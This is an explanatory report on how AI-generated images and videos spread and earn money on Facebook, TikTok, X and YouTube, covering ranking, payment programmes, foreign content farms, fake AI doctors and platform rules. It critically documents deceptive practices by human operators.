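The evidence that Facebook recommended these images to users who did not follow the pages is fairly strong. DiResta and Goldstein began to see them in their own feeds without following or liking any of the pages, and two colleagues had seen them before looking into the subject. According to Meta, posts from sources that users did not follow rose from 8 per cent of US feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

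*From shrimp Jesus to fake self-portraits*, an article by the research team in The Conversation, reports that after the team visited pages of AI-generated miniature cows, Facebook recommended AI images on all sorts of subjects rather than more cows. The system may have detected a common look in the pictures. It may instead have learned that people who respond to AI cows tend to respond to AI cabins too, which would produce the same recommendations even if the system could not recognize AI images.

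The reason the images did so well is less certain. DiResta and Goldstein only suspect that the feed promotes whatever is likely to get engagement. Facebook's ranking might favour pictures over links, or it might favour anything that gets responses, which these pictures happened to do. Alternatively, operators might have posted more, with each post doing no better than before.

| Explanation | Views per post after a page switches to pictures | Views of a picture and a link that get the same rate of response |
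|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours pictures | Rise | Picture gets more |
| Ranking favours responses | Rise | About equal |
| Operators post more | Stay flat or fall | About equal |

Posting volume contributed to these pages' success. Some uploaded dozens of pictures a day, in line with Meta's advice to post often. Volume could also help explain their biggest hits, since a page that posts more has more chances of getting a lucky one.

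The older pages changed their format and their posting rate together, so a chart of how many links and photos they posted cannot separate the effects of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page switches from 5 links a day with 2,000 views each to 40 pictures a day. If each picture also gets 2,000 views, daily views rise from 10,000 to 80,000 entirely because of volume. If each picture gets 6,000 views, daily views rise 24-fold to 240,000, with a factor of 8 from volume and a factor of 3 from more views per post. Only the factor of 3 needs an explanation in terms of ranking.

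Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) covers the US feed. In the first quarter of 2026, about one in 200 views of recommended posts went to a post with a link, compared with about one in 25 views of posts from pages and public profiles that people followed. The difference could come from a ranking that demotes links, or from one based only on responses, if people who click a link leave Facebook before they react to the post. Operators who expect a penalty also stop posting links, which lowers the share of views that go to posts with links even if no penalty exists. A picture with its link in the first comment presumably counts as a post without a link.

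Ranking by response, with some help from the volume of posts, seems the most likely explanation, because it needs no special rule for pictures and also explains why operators wrote captions that asked for comments. Facebook could change a setting that favoured one format, but if it rewards responses, operators will move to whichever format gets them next.

To settle the question, researchers would need each post's view counts among followers and non-followers, and the share of early viewers who responded. They could then compare pictures and links from the same page with similar early response rates. It would be better to run an experiment. Facebook could hide the format of posts from its ranking model for a random group of users, or a researcher could post similar pictures on a random schedule, with and without a link or a plea for comments.

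Part of this design already exists for text. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 995,629 posts and compares each post with its own author's average, after adjusting for month and weekday. This removes the advantage of authors who are already popular. It also separates AI use from requests for engagement, since authors whose writing came to look more AI-generated did not make such requests noticeably more often than authors whose writing barely changed. However, the analysis measures engagement, and isolating the effect of ranking would require data on views.

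### What commenters understood

Most comments in DiResta and Goldstein's sample did not mention AI. Many commenters congratulated the children in the images on their paintings, though neither the children nor the paintings were real. A minority posted warnings, sometimes as ready-made infographics about scams. One page had belonged to a shop in Maryland. Its older reviews praised the shop, but a later one described the content as "mostly Fake/AI". The study does not give the number of commenters in each group.

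Some of the commenters may not have been people. A 404 Media reporter messaged roughly 300 of them to find out, which took a long time because Facebook kept limiting the number of messages.

For *The illusion of reality*, published in November 2025, Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest collected 146 images from 12 Facebook pages. He classified an image as AI-generated if it had at least two kinds of visible flaw and an online detector rated it at least 60 per cent likely to be AI. He then removed about a fifth of the 11,547 comments because signs such as identical wording across pages suggested they came from bots, and discarded 160 that made no sense, which left 8,922.

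PsyPost's *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* reports that the data date from March to May 2025. That was a year after Shrimp Jesus, and the same pleas still worked. Miskolczi found the pages by searching for words such as "birthday", "no one" and "wish". Old couples celebrating anniversaries made up 14 per cent of the images, and scenes of bygone rural life made up 11.5 per cent. Another 10 per cent showed lonely or poor people, with captions inviting viewers to join them for coffee. Because he chose the pages for variety, these shares do not describe Facebook as a whole.

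The comments Miskolczi quotes are sincere. One person hoped for a relationship as long as that of a couple supposedly together for 60 years. He attributes such replies to mental shortcuts, such as accepting whatever fits an existing belief, but he infers this from the wording and did not test it on the commenters.

Neither study can show what share of viewers the images fooled. Someone who spots a fake may well scroll past without commenting, so comments over-represent believers. A survey of people who had just seen the pictures would give a better estimate.

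The pages could also make money without deceiving people. Probably very few people mistook Shrimp Jesus for a photograph, but people stopped to look at it and shared it because it was so strange. A ranking system that counts comments and shares treats a believer's "Amen" much the same as a joke.

### How much there is now

Recommended posts made up 39.0 per cent of US feed views on Facebook in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6 per cent in the second, according to Meta, up from the 24 per cent that DiResta and Goldstein reported for late 2023. A page without followers can therefore reach more people than it could then. These figures cover all recommended posts, and Meta does not report AI-generated ones separately.

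The largest count of AI content comes from Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Between 1 and 29 October 2024, Facebook users saw an "AI info" label on more than 360 million posts, reels and stories. The labels appeared more than 380 billion times, or about 13 billion a day. People clicked or otherwise acted on a label about 26 million times, roughly once for every 15,000 appearances. Without the total number of views on Facebook, nobody can calculate what share of them included a label.

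*Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that about 12 per cent of the images in a large set of election posts on X were AI-generated, and that a tenth of the users who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80 per cent of them. If sharing on Facebook is similarly concentrated, action against a fairly small number of operators would remove most of the supply, at least until others copied them.

### Labels and the recommendation penalty

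Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" in May 2024. It relied on markers that editing and image-generating software leaves in files, and photographers protested when small edits triggered the label. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) recounts how Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July without changing which images got the label. Meta later moved the label into a menu on pictures that AI had only edited.

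In October 2024, the same month as the 360 million labelled items, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) published a test of misleading political AI images from ten Facebook pages and found that none had a label. Both results can be true because Facebook's labels depended on a marker in the file or a declaration by the person posting. An operator who wants to hide the use of AI can simply not declare it and look for tools that leave no marker.

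Before the rules changed in December 2026, a Meta help page required operators to label realistic video and audio but said that the requirement "does not apply to images". The pictures that DiResta and Goldstein studied would have been exempt.

Two cases from 2026 show what Meta tolerated. In January, a page with "AI narrator" in its profile posted a video of a Buddhist monk on a cold march who asked viewers for "warmth, love and prayers". The caption linked to a page selling subscriptions, and the video got more than 100,000 views. Meta's *Potentially Misleading AI Donation Campaign Video* records that the company found no breach of its rules on misinformation or fraud. The other case involved a deceptive AI post about a conflict. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* that Meta should have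 given the post a "High Risk AI" label. By then, Meta had removed the page that posted it for engagement abuse and inauthentic accounts.

Under a rule Meta introduced on 2 December 2026, Facebook stops recommending realistic AI content if it detects that the creator has not labelled it (Hutchinson, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, 2026). It notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review, and restricts the whole page after repeated failures. Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person must carry an "AI-generated Page" tag or lose reach too. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) adds that the rule covers still images for the first time and that a label does not itself reduce reach. Meta concedes that it cannot label all AI content.

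The rule penalises hiding that content is AI-generated, but it does not penalise engagement bait. A labelled image of a log cabin with a caption that begs for engagement can still be recommended. Obviously unreal content needs no label, as Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, so Shrimp Jesus would be exempt. She also doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much harmful AI video it has failed to remove.

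Whether an operator gains by labelling depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of a post's views that come from recommendations, p the chance that Facebook catches an unlabelled post, and d the share of views that a label costs because people respond less to it. If Facebook catches a post before it has been recommended, labelling pays when

d < p × r

If r is 80 per cent and p is 25 per cent, labelling is more profitable than not labelling as long as it reduces views by less than 20 per cent. But if Facebook catches an operator, they can add the label and become eligible again, so it may be more profitable to leave everything unlabelled and correct only the posts that Facebook flags. Because Facebook also restricts whole pages, this is riskier for someone with one page than for someone with several, who can spread the offences across them.

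## Payment programmes on Facebook, TikTok and X

A Facebook page can turn its reach into money by sending readers to an outside website, as many pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study did. Platforms also pay some producers directly. Facebook, TikTok and X each run a payment programme, and YouTube shares advertising revenue with its channels. On Facebook, TikTok and X, a producer's income from views is roughly

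income = views × q × R ÷ 1,000

where q is the share of views that qualify for payment and R is the rate per 1,000 qualified views. The ranking system largely decides how many views a post gets, while the programme's rules decide q, R and who can join. A post with 1,000,000 views, of which 60 per cent qualify at $0.50 per 1,000, earns $300.

### What the platforms pay for

The table gives the terms in force in 2026. The Facebook terms come from a March post by Facebook (2026), and the others from TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) and X's *Original Content Rewards Program*. TikTok does not publish a standard rate, so the table shows the range that creators report, according to Soundstripe's *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?*, a guide on the music company's blog.

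| Programme | Who can join | What earns money | Rate per 1,000 qualified views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Content Monetization | Producers whom Facebook invites | Reels (short videos), stories, photos and text posts; a view must last five seconds and counts once per session | None given; varies with watch time and the viewer's region |
| TikTok Creator Rewards | Adults with 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days | Original videos longer than one minute | $0.40 to $1.00 |
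| X Original Content Rewards | Adult subscribers to X Premium with 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in 90 days | Original posts in any format that Premium subscribers see in the home feed | None given |

Facebook's programme is the broadest. Meta launched it in October 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported the following March that it would replace three older schemes over the next year. Because it pays for photos, a page of AI-generated pictures can earn money without sending anyone to a content farm. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, about 60 per cent of it for reels and the remaining $1.2 billion or so for stories, photos and text.

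Since March 2026, Facebook has also guaranteed an income to some creators who are already popular elsewhere. Under Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), creators with 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube can get $1,000 a month for three months, and those with more than a million can get $3,000 a month. The Keyword reports a minimum of 15 reels a month, which makes the smaller guarantee worth up to $67 a reel regardless of views. It also reports that AI-generated reels and reels already posted elsewhere qualify, though Meta's announcement mentions only "eligible reels".

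TikTok's formula combines originality, watch time, engagement and how well a video matches popular searches. The company said it would no longer favour accounts that post an excessive number of videos. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) interprets this as an admission that too many videos were competing for the same advertising money.

X has changed its terms the most. Its earlier scheme, described in X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, required 5 million impressions in three months. In early 2026, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), X more than doubled the money available and tied payments to views by Premium subscribers in the home feed. It closed the scheme on 7 September and began admitting members to a new one the next day. The new threshold is a tenth of the old one but counts only impressions from verified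 users in the home feed, so it is easier to meet only for accounts that get more than a tenth of their impressions from that source.

Minimum video lengths and counting only subscribers' views prevent some abuses, such as two-second clips and views from free fake accounts, but do little about engagement bait. X does not pay for replies, but its ranking favours posts that start arguments, so these posts reach more subscribers and earn more. Facebook tells creators to avoid engagement bait, and in the same post it explains that reactions, comments and shares can increase distribution and therefore earnings.

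### Where producers live and what they earn

*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a man in Pakistan who earned about $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page. The page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers and posted racist content, much of it AI-generated, for British audiences. One video showed a convincing likeness of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress and drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The man also runs accounts that share verses from the Quran. He said his English was poor and he had not looked at what the videos said, but the Bureau thinks he could hardly have missed the visual clues.

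Facebook pays according to where viewers live, regardless of living costs where the producer lives. At about 280 rupees to the dollar, $1,500 is about 420,000 rupees, roughly ten times the monthly minimum wage in most of Pakistan. In Britain, the same sum is well below a full-time monthly minimum wage. A dollar changed into rupees also buys far more rent and food than it would in Britain. When the rupee loses a tenth of its value against the dollar, the same views bring in 11 per cent more rupees.

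Suppose, for illustration, a producer in Britain needs $2,500 a month to keep going, a producer in Pakistan needs $250, and British viewers bring in $0.50 per 1,000 qualified views. The British producer needs 5 million qualified views a month and the Pakistani producer needs 500,000. A format that draws too few views to support anyone in Britain can therefore support many producers elsewhere, as long as they make it for viewers in rich countries.

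In November 2025, X began to show the country where each account is based. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* lists accounts that posed as American, including "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco, "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, found that some of these accounts were leading spreaders of misleading claims about US politics.

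404 Media blames the payment programmes almost entirely, but an account's location does not show why someone runs it, and some of these accounts may have had political backers. All four countries are on X's list of eligible countries, so producers there can now earn from the platform. Sri Lanka is also on the list, but Pakistan is not.

A platform could drop countries from its list of those eligible for payment, but honest creators there would lose their income too. TikTok's exclusion of South Africans from Creator Rewards has already caused a public debate, which continued even after TikTok opened a hub for sponsorship deals there, according to *TikTok offers new income route in SA* (Bannier, 2026).

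### The Sri Lankan network

In 2025, the Bureau and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, investigated a much larger operation. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka, with about 1.6 million followers and members in total. More than 90 per cent of the pages and groups featured content about migration to the UK.

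ISD started from a small cluster of pages found while monitoring hate speech. It then looked for others that followed or commented on the same pages, ran near-identical advertisements, gave invented British addresses or made the same mistakes in English, such as "fallow" for "follow". Analysts checked each page by hand. ISD linked the network to Sri Lanka through an online course in earning money on Facebook, whose videos showed pages from the network. New accounts kept joining, so the count of 128 is a minimum.

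The ten most viewed posts had a total of 45 million views. The top post, with 8.3 million, used images from a real anti-migrant rally in London in September 2025, so the network could have found an audience without AI. The most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers on the cliffs at Dover, drew 123,000 likes. Generators let the network produce lifelike crowds, placards and politicians on demand, including a clip of Starmer kissing a Labour donor. Facebook's rules required labels on realistic AI video, but ISD found none on comparable posts.

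The man behind it, Geeth Sooriyapura, claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also sells lessons in how to do it, which gives him a reason to exaggerate his earnings. Meta made money too, because 56 of the pages bought advertisements, including political ones that appeared to break its rules.

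ISD concludes that the motive was commercial. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which a campaigner against it would be unlikely to do, and the course recommended political content because it spreads fast. Sooriyapura told the Bureau that he aimed at "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants", a remark that DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) repeats.

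Hostility helped this business because it drew responses. It harmed migrants and British Muslims, who were neither the business's customers nor its intended audience. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The producer was paid, Meta sold advertising and the followers got posts they responded to. None of the three lost money from the harm, so none had a financial reason to stop. Meta's rules allowed it to reduce payment for inflammatory posts about immigration, but ISD found that the company enforced them poorly.

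The format continued after the publicity. By April 2026, DeSmog was reporting AI posts from Sri Lanka designed to anger British Facebook users about energy policy. In May, the BBC identified a page called "Great British People" that claimed to be in Yorkshire but was allegedly run by someone in Sri Lanka, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026). AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* found another page run from Sri Lanka, aimed at Australians. The page showed AI-generated protesters demanding the closure of migrant hotels, an issue more familiar in British politics, which suggests that someone had adapted a British template.

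### Supplements and AI-generated doctors

The producers in 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, promoted a supplement brand called Rosabella. They earned a commission when viewers bought its products through TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store, but nothing from views.

Harry Chang, a New Zealander, showed in a YouTube video how he made one of these advertisements. He copied the script of another account's video about liver health and changed it to present the product as a traditional remedy from Asia or Africa. He generated a woman in a surgical mask with Google's Veo 3 and a speaker on a stage with HeyGen, gave the speaker a voice from ElevenLabs, and assembled everything in the video editor CapCut. The advertisement got 1.3 million views and, according to the title of his video, made him $67,420. If both figures are right,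 he earned about $52 per 1,000 views, at least 50 times what creators report from TikTok's own programme.

In another video, he recommended health products for older people and AI presenters who look the customers' age. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, said in a recruiting video that the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. One Rosabella job advertisement asked for ten AI videos a day based on preset scripts.

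Humann, a competitor, sued Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026. It alleges that hundreds of TikTok posts made unfounded health claims, many through fictitious AI-generated doctors, and that Rosabella coached the people who made the posts in a private Discord channel. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what these third parties did. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. 404 Media considers it unclear whether the practice is illegal, because the US regulates supplements loosely.

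The harm here is harder to describe as a by-product. A Facebook page can profit even from people who recognise its pictures as fake, but a commission is paid only when a viewer buys. It therefore rewards whatever persuades people who are worried about their health, including a false doctor. The people harmed are the customers, who in principle can complain, return the product or stop buying. But most of them cannot easily tell whether a supplement works, so this is a weak check on sellers.

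The format is older than the current generators. Media Matters reports that in 2021 sellers edited their products into other people's weight-loss videos and used stock photos of doctors, and that in 2023 a network of TikTok Shop merchants began to use deepfakes of doctors. Wholly generated presenters followed, and with each change sellers had less material to find or steal.

### How producers pass on what works

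A newcomer can copy a successful post by looking at it, but cannot tell from it how its maker chose the subject, which tools they used or how they got paid. Courses and tutorials pass on this part of the strategy, much as inheritance passes on traits in a population that evolves by selection.

The Pakistani producer paid other creators for lessons and watched YouTube tutorials. In one that he sent to the Bureau, the instructor asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes its summary of the US-Iran war into CapCut, which turns the text into a video, and makes a thumbnail with ChatGPT. None of these steps requires anyone to understand the finished video. The producer also mentioned Grok and Google's image generator Whisk. He now teaches students himself and says he does not charge them.

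Sooriyapura's course teaches students to pick an audience, set up a political campaign and use ChatGPT to find topics and write posts. It claims that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster than other content. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* reports that he steers his students towards the UK and presents immigration as a strong trigger for responses. Students who follow this advice can open their own pages, which would remain if the original pages were removed.

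Copying also repeats mistakes, and shared errors such as "fallow" helped ISD connect the pages. At least one other account had used Chang's script before he changed it, and his tutorial gave viewers the altered version. Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, told 404 Media that such videos often reuse stories that had worked for real influencers.

Course selling weakens selection because sellers earn from students even after a method has stopped working, so an outdated strategy can keep spreading if its course is well advertised. Most of the large earnings figures come from people who sell lessons or recruit creators, and newcomers who believe these figures may keep making a format that loses money. X now refuses to pay for posts that are exclusively about how to earn money, which removes one reward for promoting such courses there.

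### Rules on unoriginal and undisclosed content

Meta acted first against copying. On 14 July 2025, it announced that it would reduce the reach of everything published by accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts without credit or meaningful changes, and would suspend their payments for a time. PPC Land reports that Meta had acted against 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour in the first half of the year, and that it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large producers. In March 2026, Meta clarified that small edits, basic reaction videos and compilations do not count as original, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*.

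As evidence that its approach is working, Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) reports that views of original reels, and the time people spent watching them, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Without the total for all reels, this does not show how much the share of views going to original reels grew. If total views grew by half over the same period, that share would have risen by only a third. The figures also depend on which reels Facebook's ranking showed people, so they may reflect a change in ranking with no change in what producers made.

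A rule against copying can also encourage operators to generate content. An operator who downloads someone else's video of a protest risks losing reach and pay, but one who describes the same scene to a generator gets a new file that matches nobody else's. The second operator still copies the format, which is what matters for selection, without copying the footage. Britain Today used both copied and generated material, and it was still earning in spring 2026, months after the July measures. Meta removed the page after the Bureau drew attention to it.

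X ties pay to disclosure only for AI-generated videos of armed conflict. Since 3 March 2026, days after the US and Israel began air strikes on Iran, anyone who posts one without disclosing that it is AI-generated loses payments for 90 days, and permanently after a further offence. X identifies these videos through Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, and through traces that generators leave in files. 404 Media (2026) points out that watermarks are easy to remove and that accounts may still post such videos. X's help pages don't include the number of suspensions, so the effect is unknown.

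Under its new programme, X also refuses to pay for content "created or posted using automated means". Read strictly, this rule would exclude most generated posts, but on the same page X accepts anything a creator has personally "designed, or produced", and someone who writes prompts could claim to have done that.

TikTok's 2024 announcement requires originality and does not mention AI. *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility*, a blog post by Storrito, which sells a scheduling tool, says that TikTok now excludes fully AI-generated videos and removes creators from the programme after a fourth failure to label AI content. Even if this is correct, the supplement videos would be unaffected, because Storrito says these limits do not automatically apply to TikTok Shop. TikTok might still catch them another way, since it said in July 2026 that it would test ways to detect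 accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

Withholding pay works only on people who depend on it, so it would hurt the Pakistani producer, who lives partly on Meta's payments, much more than a seller on commission or a page that sends readers to its own website. Meta's December 2026 penalty for unlabelled realistic AI content affects more producers because it cuts recommendations, and every way of making money on Facebook needs reach.

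### The platforms' own generators

The companies that wrote these rules also supply tools for making the content. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. Users can make their own videos, rework ones they see and post the results to Instagram and Facebook. Vibes is designed to let users copy formats, but a Facebook account that reuses another person's reel can lose its income. CapCut, which both the Pakistani producer's tutorial and Chang's used, belongs to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Grok belongs to the company that runs X.

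Meta presented Vibes as a source of creative inspiration and a place to experiment. This description has some merit, since a person with an idea but no camera, actors or editing skills can now make a short film and earn from it through the payment programmes. People can use a generator without deceiving anyone, and a feed made up entirely of AI videos is more open about their origin than one that mixes them, unlabelled, with real videos. The companies also have a commercial interest in a large supply of cheap videos, which gives the ranking system more to choose from and leaves more room for advertisements.

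TikTok combines promotion with warnings. It has published a guide to using AI tools responsibly and plans an in-app hub that teaches people to spot generated content, according to Biometric Update. It has also joined the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for recording where a file came from. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok released a checker in November 2026 that people can use without an account. They upload an image or video, and the tool looks for the digital watermark that TikTok's own AI features add. It can confirm that a video came from those features, but it can't detect videos made with other companies' generators, which don't carry the watermark.

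## AI-generated channels on YouTube

YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels through its Partner Program. The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated channels come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, including AI tools. Kapwing surveyed 15,000 leading channels in late 2025 and found 278 that posted only AI-generated video. Together they had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their income at about $117 million a year. The Guardian reported the totals that December.

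### How Kapwing made its estimates

For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing took the top 100 trending channels in every country from playboard.co, a site that ranks channels, and picked out the AI slop by hand. It then looked up each channel's views, subscribers and estimated yearly income on Social Blade, a site that tracks social media accounts.

The 278 channels are just under 2 per cent of the total, but they were far more common in some countries. Kapwing found 20 in Pakistan's top 100, 14 in Egypt's, 11 in South Korea's and nine in the United States'. Lists of trending channels overrepresent fast-growing ones, so the share among all YouTube channels is probably lower. Kapwing cites a July 2025 Guardian analysis in which nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels showed only AI-generated content.

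The income figure is the least reliable. Social Blade does not know what YouTube pays channels, so it estimates a range from annual views, and Kapwing used the midpoint. For Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, this gave $4.25 million a year on 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per 1,000 views. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom, in which cute pets defeat wild animals, also works out to about $2. Short videos usually earn much less per view than long ones. At an illustrative $0.10 per 1,000 views, the monkey channel would earn about $207,000 a year. Kapwing also does not know whether these channels are in the Partner Program.

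Kapwing sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in separating careless "slop" from artist-led AI work that is "gaining respect". The lists are public, so other people could repeat the count, but they might define slop differently.

Kapwing also opened a new account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It counted 104 (21 per cent) as AI-generated and 165 (33 per cent) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical video that is often AI-generated. The two groups overlap. This is weak evidence because it comes from one account on one occasion, and the feed adapts to what the viewer spends time watching. Kapwing acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the result comes from the ranking or from the number of uploads. YouTube could find out by comparing the share of AI videos among uploads with their share among recommendations.

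Other investigators have counted AI channels in particular genres. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) covers 26 linked news channels in English and Russian. DFRLab, which investigates online manipulation, is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found 24 channels that post only or mainly AI-generated courtroom, legal and police bodycam videos.

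| Count | Channels | Total views | Average per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, leading channels in every country | 278 | 63 billion | 227 million |
| DFRLab, linked news channels | 26 | 1.8 billion | 69 million |
| Indicator, legal and courtroom channels | 24 | 1.7 billion | 71 million |

These counts support Kapwing's finding that AI channels can reach enormous audiences, but they cannot confirm its total. One of the channels DFRLab examined had more than a billion views, which raises the average well above the roughly 30 million views each that the others averaged. Some of the accounts are also much older than the current generators, so their totals may include views of earlier, unrelated videos.

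### Invented political news

The Guardian reported that channels posting fake videos attacking Britain's Labour Party received 1.2 billion views in 2025. The Facebook pages run from Pakistan and Sri Lanka had attracted an audience with similar material.

The channels in DFRLab's network mixed real news with invented events in the same tone and style. On 2 January 2026, one called Expert News falsely announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. The operators used AI for scripts, voices and thumbnails, and some channels had AI-generated presenters at news desks. At least one channel published video descriptions that still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

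Several of these channels focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025. By winter they had largely switched to Ukraine and US foreign policy, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab interprets this as a way of testing which subjects get the most engagement. The news had also changed, which could explain part of the shift. But eight channels stopped posting at the same time and resumed together, which suggests that one operator controlled them all and could move them to a new subject at once.

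Individual videos got anywhere from a handful of views to millions. DFRLab found that the Ukraine videos reached a large total audience even though many of the channels had few subscribers, and it suspects that YouTube's recommendations brought in the other viewers.

In the United States, the successful formula of 2026 was videos about the collapse of states run by Democrats. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, describes videos in which companies flee California, shops run out of food and teachers quit in large numbers. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. The news site Semafor found other channels reporting that GM and Ford were closing plants there, although neither company has had a factory in the state for decades. The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told Semafor that it had worked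 with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts since January, which YouTube then removed.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a related network of channels that used real people as presenters. Its videos had at least 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Most titles gave a Democratic politician's name and a verb in capital letters, followed by a scandal or bad economic news. One title described New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as panicking over hotel closures, but the video made the opposite claim. Titles like this get people to click, so the script only has to keep them watching.

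Videos seem able to rank well whatever their politics. One presenter, "Felmon", began on a channel that attacked Donald Trump, where one video got about 129,000 views. The channel stopped posting in May, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular, and a few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel criticising Democrats. Indicator found deepfakes of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Trump, that drew more than a million views with stories of legal trouble for Trump's allies.

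An internal dashboard that Semafor found showed that about 85 per cent of one anti-Democrat channel's viewers were American, 80 per cent were men and 80 per cent were over 55. Three other channels had almost the same audience. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, thought that most of the commenters were real people.

### Video for children

Children's videos show the same pressure outside politics. *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) gives examples that include cartoon animals performing repetitive tasks, hypnotic loops and supposedly educational videos with garbled information. A young child cannot easily tell that a lesson is wrong and may keep watching. The ranking can therefore record a long viewing time for a video that teaches nothing.

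On 1 April 2026, Gioino reported that more than 200 organisations and experts had signed an open letter to YouTube and Google, organised by the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The signatories want YouTube to ban AI-generated video from YouTube Kids, its app for children, and to ban AI-generated video made for children from the main site. They also want YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18. Fairplay argues that no rule will be enough as long as the videos make money.

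Fairplay says that the top AI slop channels aimed at children earn more than $4.25 million a year. This figure probably comes from Kapwing's estimate of $4,251,500 for Bandar Apna Dost alone and has the same weaknesses. Kapwing also does not describe that channel as being for children.

YouTube says that it limits AI content in YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels, and that 15 channels named in a New York Times investigation were not in the app. It is developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but has given no date. Rachel Franz of Fairplay objects that YouTube acts mainly on channels that journalists have found. She points to 2017, when YouTube removed 150,000 videos after the "Elsagate" scandal, in which videos used familiar characters such as Elsa from *Frozen* to disguise violent and sexual material. Producers were already exploiting children's recommendations then, well before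 they had today's generators.

### Payment rules and what producers did next

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. YouTube called this a minor update, since such videos had never qualified for payment. The rule applies to a channel as a whole. A channel can use the same intro and outro in every video, as long as the average viewer can clearly tell that the content differs between videos. Reviewers cannot watch everything, so they may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the titles and descriptions.

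When Kapwing collected its data about three months later, Bandar Apna Dost may have lost its pay, but it was still on the site, and many of its 500 or more videos had identical set-ups. Operators can also easily pass a test of whether videos look different by having a generator swap the characters and setting.

Particle's *YouTube Terminates Two Major AI Fake-Trailer Channels Over Misleading Practices* reports that Screen Culture and KH Studio, which made fake film trailers with AI and had over a billion views, lost their advertising income. They got it back by labelling their uploads "fan", "parody" or "concept" trailers, but later dropped the labels. YouTube then terminated both channels under its rules on spam and misleading descriptions. Producers who expect YouTube to review them only once have good reason to stop following the rules afterwards.

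In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority for the year while promising support for good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Kapwing rechecked its 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels that month and found 16 of them gone. Net Influencer reports that 11 no longer existed and five were empty. The 16 had about 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. They accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the views and 16 per cent of the subscribers in Kapwing's totals for the 278 channels. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication, reported at least 18 affected channels by the end of the month and noted that the genre was still common on YouTube.

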